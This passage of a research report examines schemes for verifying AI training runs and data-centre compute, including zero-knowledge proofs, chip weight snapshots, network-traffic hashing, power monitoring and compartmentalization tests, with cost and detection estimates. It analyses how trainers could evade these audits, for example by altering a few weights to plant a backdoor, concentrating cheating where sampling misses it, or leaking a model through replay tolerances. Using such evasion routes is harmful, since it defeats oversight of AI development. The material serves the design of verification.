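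If the trainer makes a small change, only the entries it changed would fail a check. The change affects everything the model computes afterwards, but the next layer starts from the altered values and computes correctly. Peigné and colleagues argue that an error which reaches a layer's output changes the committed root, and that the proof catches it there. However, the trainer hashes the output after making the change, and nobody has a correct root to compare it with.

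Sampling is also unlikely to catch a change to a few of the weights. One of the larger weight matrices in the model has 872 million entries. If the trainer alters 1,000 of them after an update to plant a backdoor, 4,605 samples have about a 0.5 percent chance of including an altered entry. Replay with a tolerance has a similar weakness.

The estimated number of equations for a full-step proof omits the optimizer. Checking just one square root and one division for each of the 405 billion weights would take about 160 trillion equations, six times the estimate for the whole step. The auditor would therefore have to sample the weight update as well.

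### What the sampling of steps adds to the risk

These probabilities apply only to tensors that the auditor challenges. In their security analysis, Peigné and colleagues assume that the auditor samples 1,000 steps and that 1 percent of all steps are bad. The chance that the sample misses every bad step is then 0.004 percent, which is far larger than 1 in 10²⁰ and makes up nearly all of the total. If only one step in 100,000 is bad, the sample misses every bad step 99 percent of the time.

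The suggested programme provides less protection than this analysis implies, because most of its challenges cover a single operator. Each layer has seven large matrix products in the forward pass and two more for each of these in the backward pass, for a total of 2,646 per step across all layers. If the trainer falsified one forward product in each of 1,000 steps, all 10,610 challenges together would have only about a 17 percent chance of checking a falsified product. If the trainer falsified every product in those steps, the auditor would almost certainly find one.

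Faulty hardware could also make an honest trainer fail challenges. In a run of this size, Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong value without reporting a fault. The rerun would not repeat the error, so the trainer could not reproduce the hashes it had committed to. With 10,610 challenges over 100,000 steps, up to about 10 could fail for this reason at the low estimate and 100 at the high one. Rejecting a run at the first failure would therefore reject honest trainers, but forgiving that many failures could let a dishonest trainer blame its changes on the hardware. Peigné and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

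### Which costs are measured

| Item | Share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the computation repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing six tensors per layer | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimized kernel |
| Storing 100 steps of weights (81 TB) | under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Total during training | about 2–10% | Sum, extrapolated to 405 billion weights |
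| Genesis proof and challenges | about 0.33% | Estimate |

The best-supported figure is the overhead of making the computation repeatable, which rose with text length from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 3.9 percent at 4,096 and 8.2 percent at 8,192. Most of it comes from the backward pass of attention, where many parts of the GPU add to the same gradients and must do so in a fixed order. This overhead is far less than Open-1B's fivefold compute, because the trainer only has to repeat the result on its own kind of hardware.

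In the test, each GPU stored a share of the weights and fetched the rest when it needed them. Large runs often also split single matrix products among the GPUs in a server. For messages above 128 megabytes, Nvidia's fastest method of adding up the pieces did not give repeatable results, and the settings that did reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné and colleagues estimate that this could add 6 to 10 percent to the time per step, for a total increase of 8 to 20 percent. They expect the real effect to be smaller and propose a custom kernel to avoid most of it.

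The hashing figure assumes better software than the proposal's current kernel, which adds 1.6 to 3.3 percent. It also assumes that a GPU can hash 80 to 120 gigabytes per second. That rate needs testing, because Poseidon is slow on ordinary hardware and, according to the proposal, network processors hash less than 1 gigabyte per second with it.

The 81 terabytes cover only the weights. To rerun an optimizer update, the trainer also needs Adam's two averages, which would add about 324 terabytes for 100 steps if stored as 32-bit numbers. A large cluster could still store this much, but 100 steps last only about 37 minutes, since the paper's figures of about 10 million GPU-hours, 16,384 GPUs and 100,000 steps imply about 22 seconds per step. The auditor has to choose its challenges within those 37 minutes, or the trainer must keep full checkpoints and recompute older steps from them exactly.

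### How firm the proving times are

The proving times are based on 90 equations per multiply-add, though the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 150, and a rate of one million equations per second on each GPU. Nobody has measured either number for these circuits. The times also depend on the assumption that a step contains only 2,048 tokens.

Batch size matters because each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. With a batch of 4.7 million tokens, as in Open-1B, one entry would take 4.7 million multiply-adds instead of 2,048. A full-step proof with the same number of samples would take about 20 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $1 million. The auditor could instead challenge one GPU's share of the gradient, but this would leave the other shares unchecked.

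The estimates may also understate the work of opening the Merkle trees. They include six openings per sampled entry, at about 1,500 equations each. But an entry of a large matrix product depends on 16,384 inputs and 16,384 weights. Opening each one separately would take about 49 million equations, 33 times as many as the multiply-adds need. The trainer can avoid most of this by hashing whole rows of inputs and whole columns of weights. However, the backward pass uses the rows of the same weight matrices, so it would need a second tree or another arrangement.

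### Why the 500,000-fold estimate measures something else

Peigné and colleagues cite *Verifying International Agreements on AI* for an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would add about 500,000 times the resources used for training. They describe their own overhead of 2 to 10 percent as roughly five orders of magnitude lower. The comparison is misleading because the earlier figure is for proving the training computation itself, while the 2 to 10 percent includes no proofs, only the extra resources the trainer uses during the run so that an auditor can check parts of it later.

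The new components don't reduce the computation needed to prove each operation. Each multiply-add takes 90 equations, and a GPU proves a million equations per second, or about 11,000 multiply-adds. In training, the same GPU performs roughly 200 trillion multiply-adds per second. Proving every multiply-add this way would therefore take about 20 billion times as much computation as the training, far more than the earlier estimate.

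The proposal reduces the compute needed by proving only a small part of the training run. A full-step proof covers roughly one in 10,000 of the step's multiply-adds, and the suggested programme contains only ten such proofs. Sampling steps, as VeriML does, would not reduce the compute enough on its own. With a 500,000-fold overhead, proving just ten of 100,000 steps in full would take 50 times as much compute as the whole run. Sampling entries within each tensor makes the proofs practical, but it also lets small deliberate changes go undetected.

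Complete proofs may also come to require less computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop held in May by the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, says that researchers have narrowed the gap for inference over the past two years. Progress on inference doesn't automatically carry over to training, which adds the backward pass and the optimizer.

### What the design does not cover

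The design applies to a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, trained in one data centre. Peigné and colleagues leave four things for later:

- Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many sub-networks. The choice depends on the data, so the trainer would also have to record and prove it.
- In reinforcement learning, the trainer cannot commit to the data beforehand. It would have to prove how the model produced each text and how the reward was calculated.
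- When a run spans several data centres, different parties may control the links between them, and the auditor would have to combine several network records.
- The taps cannot see traffic between GPUs in the same server, so a matrix product split among those GPUs has no outside witness.

These are large gaps for a method aimed at the frontier. Peigné and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as frontier mixture-of-experts models, and say that reinforcement learning is increasingly important to what leading models can do.

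Even for dense models, Peigné and colleagues list nine further open problems, and they consider a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest. zkDL and Kaizen have proved backward passes in fixed-point arithmetic, but nobody has done so for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné and colleagues want a demonstration with at least a million weights, and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

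The 2026 zero-knowledge proposal estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and that custom verification chips would take six to ten years. The 36-month estimate depends on cryptographers, hardware engineers and machine-learning researchers all making progress at the same time. In a request for research funding, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), Wang, one of the proposal's three authors, writes that the most likely failure is that every protocol found will be either robust but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack.

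*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps and random sampling from committed records, but its first choice is to evaluate the evidence in a computing facility cut off from outside networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative second choice. If both parties trust such a facility and it has the right kind of GPUs, it can replay a challenged step exactly and compare complete hashes. This takes about as much computation as the original step and would expose even a single altered entry.

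## Whole runs and whole data centres: chip snapshots, partial re-running and network records

Replaying or proving every step of a declared run gives the auditor no evidence about a second, undeclared run. Suppose a company owns 50,000 GPUs and declares a run that used 30,000 of them for three months. Even if the auditor checks that whole run, the other 20,000 GPUs could have been training a forbidden model. At the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, about 10^15 operations per second, they could have performed 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. To find undeclared computation, the auditor has to start with the chips or the data centre and make the trainer account for what the chips computed.

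### What the law counts as one run

Many rules on AI apply to whole models, so the auditor also needs to know which jobs belong to a model's training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission (2025) notes in its guidelines that it can also designate other models. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

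The total covers more than one job on one cluster. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must count all computation that contributes directly to changes in the weights, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the first large pre-training run and treats later versions as the same model.

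Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic texts and 10^24 for fine-tuning. Each job is below the threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above it. An auditor who checked only the pre-training run, however thoroughly, would wrongly conclude that the presumption doesn't apply.

Developers often make a smaller model from a larger one by distillation, in which the smaller model learns from the larger one's outputs, or by quantization, which stores the larger model's weights in a shorter number format. In both cases, the larger model's compute also counts towards the smaller model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

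If a second company modifies a model, the GPAI guidelines suggest treating that company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback threshold for companies that cannot know or estimate the original figure. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

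No measurement on a chip corresponds directly to this legal total. A chip that generates text performs the same operations whether a customer reads the text or a later model trains on it. The auditor therefore needs both a complete account of what the chips did and records showing which jobs belong to the same model.

### Weight snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal gets its account from the chips. During training, each chip's memory holds a part of the model's weights, which change at every step and depend on the whole history of the run. The proposal uses them as a fingerprint:

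1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the trainer's storage and saves a hash where the trainer cannot change it.
2. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of everything the trainer owns. For each one, the inspector confirms the serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the saved hashes.
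3. For every hash, the trainer provides a hashed transcript of the run that produced those weights.
4. The trainer enters the full transcript into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. There, they replay parts of it and check whether the run followed the rules.

If a chip took part in a secret run, its snapshot contains weights that can't be traced to any declared run, so the inspector doesn't need to suspect a particular run beforehand. The trainer has to supply transcripts for small runs as well, because the inspector can't tell from a fragment of the weights how large the run was.

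As with Proof-of-Learning, the trainer could forge a transcript that ends at the right weights, and here the trainer also knows the true history. Shavit leaves a provably secure check as an open problem. As a partial defence, the chip could log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody yet knows which weights a snapshot will contain.

A trainer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed. An agreement that allowed fine-tuning would need an exception, with a reference to the earlier run so that the compute of both runs can be added together.

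### How many chips an inspector has to examine

Let H be the number of operations in the run, a the number a chip performs per day, and T the length of the run in days. The run then occupies at least H / (aT) chips. If the trainer owns C chips, a randomly chosen one took part with probability H / (aTC). If chips save an average of f snapshots per day at random times, a participating chip saved at least one with probability 1 − e^(−fT). One inspection therefore finds evidence of the run with probability

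q = H / (aTC) · (1 − e^(−fT))

and to find it with probability p, the inspector must examine

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips. This is the version of Shavit's formula in which one round of inspections covers the whole run.

Suppose a trainer owns 100,000 H100s, each saving a snapshot every ten days on average, and does a 30-day run of 10^25 operations. The run needs at least 3,858 chips, or 3.9 percent of the total. About 95 percent of these will save a snapshot during the run, so q is 3.7 percent. Detecting the run with 90 percent probability takes 62 inspections a month, or about 750 a year. The table gives Shavit's own figures for the same conditions.

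| Operations in the run | Inspections per year with 100,000 chips | With 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are much easier to find because they occupy more chips. For a run the size of GPT-3's, the inspector would have to examine about a quarter of the stockpile each year. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a trainer avoid detection, since each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit suggests that an international inspectorate treat all of them as one owner.

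He estimates that 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, if each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The formula guarantees this chance of detection only for runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations does not prove a violation, because the trainer could have stopped before reaching the limit. To enforce a limit of 10^25 operations, the inspector would have to set H to half that, which raises the number of inspections in the example to about 1,500 a year.

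Exempt chips are a larger problem. GPUs also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish these from training. Until there is one, he would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. If 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s were exempt, they could complete 10^25 operations in 12 days at peak speed.

The register also has to be complete. Shavit thinks this is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. But by then companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features.

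### Re-running part of the declared work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes partial re-running, which needs no snapshots from the chips. The trainer keeps transcripts of its workloads, and the two sides re-run a random selection in a data centre they both trust. The unit of verification is a declared job or part of one. As with sampled training steps, a small selection usually exposes widespread false reporting.

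Re-running shows whether the declared jobs are genuine. To rule out undeclared jobs, the auditor also has to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s can perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations. If the transcripts account for 95 percent of this capacity, the remaining 5 percent is 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU threshold.

In practice the gap would be much larger, because GPUs wait for data, sit idle between jobs and rarely reach peak speed. Compute accounting therefore works best as an upper bound on the size of any secret run, and the auditor needs other evidence to tighten that bound.

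Two treaty proposals from 2025 provide for such evidence. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) proposes "digital perimeters", which commit to all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, so the unit is a piece of that traffic. Harack considers some agreements workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Their units range from one chip's activity to what an employee knows about an entire project. According to the paper, states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, but not yet, because many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested against attack.

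New chip features take years to reach data centres, because AI chips have long lead times and the old ones stay in use. Devices outside the chips could arrive sooner. Ulyssean built a prototype network tap in 2025 and Amodo built another in 2026, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists deployment in weeks or months as a design requirement, but nobody has yet shown that this is achievable.

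### Checking the unexplained time with a power meter

A power meter could help the auditor distinguish idle or permitted time from hidden training. In most large training runs, the GPUs alternate in step between computing and exchanging gradients, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. The unit is a window of time on one or more GPUs. The auditor learns nothing about the weights or the data.

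In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around a GPU's supply cable to record 23.4 hours of its current. A detector fitted only to permitted work (idling and inference) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways.

The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the trainer trains a model during that recording, the detector can classify training as normal and later miss it without warning. The auditor would have to supervise the recording and probably repeat it whenever the permitted work changed.

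*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested how much extra compute a trainer needs to hide training inside declared inference. The most effective disguise escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Even an imperfect detector can therefore slow a secret run considerably, although a state with spare chips might accept the slowdown.

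Power readings give a much weaker limit on total hidden computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates a worst-case bound for an auditor who has only a power meter and a check of the declared number format. Further checks and assumptions about the declared work reduce this bound to about a twentieth. Some inputs are physical estimates, so the lowest bound needs experimental confirmation.

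All these tests assume that training and inference look different from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this difference may shrink as the two become more alike.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

A trainer who runs a secret job still has to get the result out of the cluster to use it elsewhere. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a gateway on every data connection between the cluster and the outside. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the trainer keeps the traffic. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the trainer must show in a secure facility that declared work produced exactly the data behind those hashes.

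Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so the trainer can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes. The gateway overwrites parts of the messages that could carry hidden information and sends the messages on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it uses, so neither can choose the result.

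Cankaya and colleagues call the group of network packets covered by one hash the "verification unit" and let the parties choose its size. They calculate the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with one token per packet. The table extends their calculation to groups of 100 packets.

| Packets in one hash | Hashes stored per year | Output to reproduce for one challenge |
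|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 petabytes | 1 token |
| 100 | 2 petabytes | 100 tokens |
| All packets in a month | 12 hashes | A month of the cluster's output |

These units don't have to start and end where jobs do. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives two answers, one of 120 tokens and one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. For that hash to be reproduced, the trainer has to supply both prompts and record which tokens the hash covers.

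Very small units can also reveal secrets. If a hash covers a single token in a predictable message, the auditor can hash every token in a vocabulary of about 200,000 and look for the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per message, or a group of, say, 100 packets, which leaves too many combinations to try.

The trainer's copy of a year's traffic would take up about 1,260 petabytes. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Sending several tokens in each message and compressing the records would considerably reduce the storage needed. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

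The estimates are for a cluster that answers customers' requests. In a training cluster, the most important output is the finished model, and reproducing it from its inputs means repeating the whole run. To avoid that, the auditor would need intermediate states, as in the replay schemes, or further taps on the cables inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe such taps separately.

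A run may also use several data centres. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, its author, Naci Cankaya, suggests treating each cluster as an island whose incoming and outgoing traffic needs an explanation. Recording all the traffic between clusters would be expensive, so the auditor could instead tap randomly chosen cables at times the trainer cannot predict.

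Nobody has yet built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also requires guards or sensors to make sure there is no other way out of the building. Specialists would have to try to break the gateway before anyone relied on it.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers, where a trainer can hide information if replay allows small numerical differences. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would largely prevent this leak.

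### Is exact replay too much to ask?

One participant in the same discussion objects that exact replay depends on every part of the system: the software framework, the mathematical libraries, the compiler, the network software and every custom kernel. Variation in any of them can spoil the result, and any software update can introduce it. The burden would also fall on honest users and give them a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips.

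Cankaya replies that inference already gives identical results under fixed conditions in several widely used systems. Developers also want repeatable inference for their own purposes, because it makes reinforcement learning more stable. Cankaya lists what the trainer must record for inference, including the chip model, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, and the versions of all software and kernels. The trainer must also record the batch size, unless it uses kernels whose results don't depend on it.

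The critic accepted this answer for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by the previous one. That makes sampling harder, but stored checkpoints make it possible. Peigné and colleagues measured low overhead on eight GPUs, which suggests that the objection overstates the overhead at small scale. The objection remains a serious concern for thousands of GPUs. Cankaya himself would begin with inference and audit trained models until methods for auditing training are ready.

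Faulty hardware would cause false alarms here too, and if they are frequent, the auditor may get used to ignoring them. Under Cankaya's draft, the parties would measure the usual causes of false alarms beforehand and agree on a procedure for investigating the rest. This is sensible, but the draft doesn't specify the procedure, and critics in the discussion doubt that it could reliably distinguish cheating from error.

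*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that its author knows of no prototype that meets the thresholds at which checking inference would be certain to slow training substantially.

### Keeping secrets during replay

An auditor that owns the machine replaying the work can be sure which program ran, but that machine then holds the trainer's weights, code and customer messages. Cankaya's draft keeps the machine inside the trainer's facility and lets only short results in an agreed format leave.

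A strict limit on outgoing data protects weights much better than ideas. At one kilobit per second, copying a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, but sending a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. A rival might value the method more than the weights, since the method would improve all its future models.

The trainer could avoid this risk by replaying the work on its own hardware and showing the auditor only hashes and sizes. But the auditor could then no longer read the program to see whether it trains a model, and would need a test based on what can be observed from outside.

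### Pieces too small to contain a training run

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes such a test. It calls a data centre's work compartmentalized if the work can be divided into pieces that stay within set limits. Inference naturally meets this condition, but large training runs cannot.

Before the work starts, the trainer commits to a fixed set of files, including the model's weights and the program that runs the model. Afterwards, the trainer divides the recorded traffic into pieces, each with an input and an output. Every piece must be reproducible from the fixed files and its own input alone, and its input, output and computation must stay below agreed limits. The auditor challenges random pieces and checks that the replay gives the committed output within those limits.

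In inference, the answer depends only on the prompt and the fixed files. The prompt is small: each token number takes about two bytes, so even a million tokens take only about 2 megabytes. In training, however, each step depends on the weights that the previous steps produced. Those weights cannot be among the fixed files, because they did not exist when the trainer committed to them.

The table shows what this means for a model with a trillion weights, assuming 16-bit weights and 32-bit averages for the Adam optimizer.

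| Piece of work | Data needed in addition to the fixed files |
|---|---|
| Answering a prompt of a million tokens | 2 megabytes |
| A whole training run on a trillion tokens | 2 terabytes |
| A single training step | 10 terabytes |

If the trainer declares the whole run as one piece, the training data are a million times larger than the limit allows. The run also takes about three million times as much computation as processing the prompt, assuming the usual two operations per weight per token for inference and six for training. If the trainer divides the run into steps, each step needs the current weights and optimizer state as input, and these are five million times the size of the prompt. Compressing the data or using a different training method could reduce these numbers, but the reduction would have to be enormous.

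The auditor can therefore rule out a large training run without knowing what the program does, because any algorithm that builds up a large model over many steps has to carry a large state forward. The paper argues that even specially designed algorithms could not pass the test during a frontier training run. This test is a more promising basis for a claim about a whole data centre than a detector that looks for typical signs of training, which a new algorithm might not show.

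The argument holds only if the auditor sees all the traffic between the pieces. If chips could pass a large state to one another over an unmonitored cable, or keep it in memory from one piece to the next, the trainer could leave it out of a declared piece. The auditor also has to limit how often the trainer replaces the fixed files, because a new set could contain newly trained weights.

A less demanding option is to limit how much data the groups of chips can exchange. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which such limits distinguished training from inference. The auditor then has to examine only information about the traffic, such as its volume, and not the messages. But the trainer might find a training method that exchanges less data, and the limits don't test whether the declared inputs produce the outputs, as replay does.

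Passing the compartment test supports the claim that no large training run took place in a data centre, but the centre could still have contributed to training elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation can consist of generating texts with the current model, and each could pass as ordinary inference. The trainer could then use the texts to update the weights in a different data centre. The EU counts synthetic data generation towards training compute, so the first centre could supply a substantial part of the compute that the law attributes to the model.

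The auditor also has to know about the other data centre. A participant in the discussion of Cankaya's draft points out that the design fails if a government and its companies can build a site the auditor doesn't know about. Cankaya agrees and considers finding such sites mainly a political problem. Snapshots, power meters and network taps produce evidence only at sites where someone has installed them, so a claim about everything a country trains depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

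## The same run audited at each unit: a worked comparison

The developers of each scheme measured it on a different model, so their results are hard to compare. Applying every unit to the same run makes the comparison easier. The following run is invented, with round numbers:

- The model has 400 billion weights in 100 layers and represents each token by 16,384 numbers.
- Training takes 1,000,000 steps of 16 million tokens each.
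- A cluster of 16,000 GPUs needs six seconds per step, so the run lasts about 69 days.
- A full saved state takes up 4.8 terabytes. That is 12 bytes per weight: four for the weight itself and eight for Adam's two averages.

The run resembles that of Llama 3.1 405B. At the usual six operations per weight per token, it takes 3.84 × 10^25 operations, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 for the real model. Meta's learning-rate schedule covered 1,200,000 steps. This is not a reported count of the steps actually run, but the model's compute and batch sizes imply a similar number, about 1.16 million.

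Peigné and colleagues assumed only 100,000 steps for the same model. Their figures imply that their store of weights from the last 100 steps would cover 37 minutes of training, but at six seconds per step it would cover ten minutes.

### What the records take up

Saving the full state at every step would take 4.8 exabytes. The storage system Meta used for Llama 3 held 240 petabytes, so the trainer would need 20 such systems and would fill the first in three and a half days. Saving every 1,000th state would take 4.8 petabytes, or 2 percent of one system.

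Hashes take far less space. If the trainer records six 32-byte hashes per layer at every step, as Peigné and colleagues propose, a run with 100 layers and 1,000,000 steps produces 6 × 32 × 100 × 1,000,000 bytes, or about 19 gigabytes. Hashing the full state once per step adds another 32 megabytes.

Computing the hashes is more demanding than storing them. With 16 million tokens in a batch, the six tensors add up to about 215 terabytes per step, or 13 gigabytes per GPU. If each GPU hashed 100 gigabytes per second, hashing would take about 2 percent of each step's time.

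So hashes are cheap to keep, and full states are not.

### Checking one step in a thousand

Suppose 10,000 of the million steps are improper, and the auditor can afford to replay 0.1 percent of the run. It can replay 1,000 random steps, or one random segment of 1,000 steps. If a replay always exposes an improper step, the sampling formula gives these chances of missing them all:

| Where the 10,000 improper steps are | 1,000 random steps | One random segment |
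|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random over the run | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| In ten whole segments | 0.004% | 99% |

The choice of unit matters only when the cheating is concentrated. (When it is scattered, an average segment contains ten improper steps, which an auditor who compares only the end states within a tolerance might still overlook.)

### Rebuilding the state before a sampled step

This comparison leaves out the computation needed to reach the sampled step. To replay step 637,412, the auditor needs the state after step 637,411. If the last checkpoint is from step 637,000, someone first has to repeat 411 steps.

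With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a random step is on average about 500 steps after the previous checkpoint. Rebuilding the state separately for each of 1,000 checks would therefore take about 500,000 steps, or half the run. But some checks fall in the same segment, and one replay up to the last of them covers them all. This reduces the total to about 37 percent of the run, still far more than the 0.1 percent the auditor set out to replay.

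More frequent checkpoints shorten the rebuilding but take up more storage. The table uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the run at about $53 million, and a storage price of $18 million per exabyte. The storage price comes from the hard-drive estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, with one euro treated as one dollar, and excludes the servers that house the drives.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Share of the run replayed for 1,000 checks | Storage and replay together |
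|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 exabytes | 0.1% | $86 million |
| 10 | 480 petabytes | 0.55% | $9 million |
| 50 | 96 petabytes | 2.5% | $3 million |
| 100 | 48 petabytes | 4.9% | $3.5 million |
| 1,000 | 4.8 petabytes | 37% | $20 million |

At these prices, the best interval is around 50 steps, and the audit adds about 6 percent to the cost of the run. The exact optimum matters little, since an interval of 100 steps costs almost the same.

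Trainers have their own reason to save this often, because an interruption destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Llama's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. If the invented run were interrupted at that rate and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 100 minutes, it would lose an average of 50 minutes of work each time, and more than a quarter of its computing time overall. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, it would lose under 3 percent. A trainer would therefore write the more frequent checkpoints even without an audit, and the audit adds the storage needed to keep them.

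### Drawing the steps while the states still exist

The trainer can avoid most of the rebuilding if the draw takes place during the run. Suppose it always keeps the last 100 full states, which take up 480 terabytes. After it publishes the hashes for a step, it uses a public random value to determine, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, whether to store the state before that step permanently. By the end, it has stored about 1,000 states. They take up 4.8 petabytes, the same as a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but each check requires replaying only one step.

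If the replay is not exact, the auditor also needs the recorded state after the step to measure how far the replayed state is from it, which doubles the permanent storage. The trainer also has to write 4.8 terabytes every six seconds, or 0.8 terabytes per second. Llama's storage system could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so this is possible, but it would use 40 percent of the system's throughput for the whole run.

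Liu and Sharma's scheme doesn't need this store, because it replays each sampled step while the old state is still in memory. At their 1 percent sampling rate, it would replay 10,000 steps of the invented run.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that if an auditor checks during the run, the trainer may learn from early checks which parts the auditor prefers and cheat elsewhere. They recommend waiting until training has finished, if possible. Choosing steps by independent random draws, with the same chance for every step, largely avoids the problem.

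### One altered step

If only one step is improper, checking 0.1 percent of the run has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, whether the auditor replays 1,000 single steps or one segment. At Liu and Sharma's checking rate, the chance is 1 percent. They remark that a trainer would then need about 100 full training runs to get one past the checks, which is true if the trainer alters about 460 steps but not if the trainer alters only one.

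The auditor has a better chance of finding the altered step if the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and it rebuilds the states between them itself. It then repeats 37 percent of the run with the declared procedure, which gives it a 37 percent chance of finding the step if it compares the results with the recorded hashes.

This advantage disappears if the trainer does the rebuilding, as in AFTune, Jin and colleagues' system for clients who have a model fine-tuned in the cloud. The trainer reconstructs the missing state on its own GPUs and passes it to a TEE, which compares its hash with the recorded one. A match shows that this is the state the trainer recorded, but a trainer who cheated earlier in the segment can repeat the cheating during the reconstruction and still get a match. The TEE then checks only the sampled part.

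In either case, the rebuilt state has to match the original bit for bit, or the recorded hash is useless.

Finding a single altered step with certainty requires repeating or proving every step. If a second trainer repeats the run, as in Verde by Arun and colleagues, 100 checkpoints occupy 480 terabytes. If the two runs disagree, the search narrows to 10,000 steps, then to 100 and then to one, and the reruns take about 17 hours. Complete zero-knowledge proofs of training that changes every weight exist only for networks more than 30,000 times smaller than the invented model.

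Silent hardware errors would complicate even complete coverage. At the rate Peigné and colleagues cite, one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, the hypothetical run of about 27 million GPU-hours would contain roughly 270 to 2,700 of them. Meta traced six of Llama's interruptions to silent errors, but that count excludes any errors it didn't notice.

If each error falls in a different step and changes a recorded hash, an auditor who replays 1,000 random steps will find between zero and three errors. An auditor who replays 37 percent of the run will find between 100 and 1,000. The deliberately altered step would be one more mismatch among them.

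### One altered layer in one step

AFTune divides training into blocks, each covering a group of neighbouring layers over a group of consecutive steps. The trainer records the values that pass between blocks, and the TEE recomputes randomly chosen blocks. For Llama-3.1-8B, blocks of four layers and eight steps added 21 percent to the training time. Checking one block took 48 seconds on a processor with a TEE.

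Smaller blocks do not help to find a change confined to one layer of one step. At the same 0.1 percent sampling rate, the auditor of the invented run has these options:

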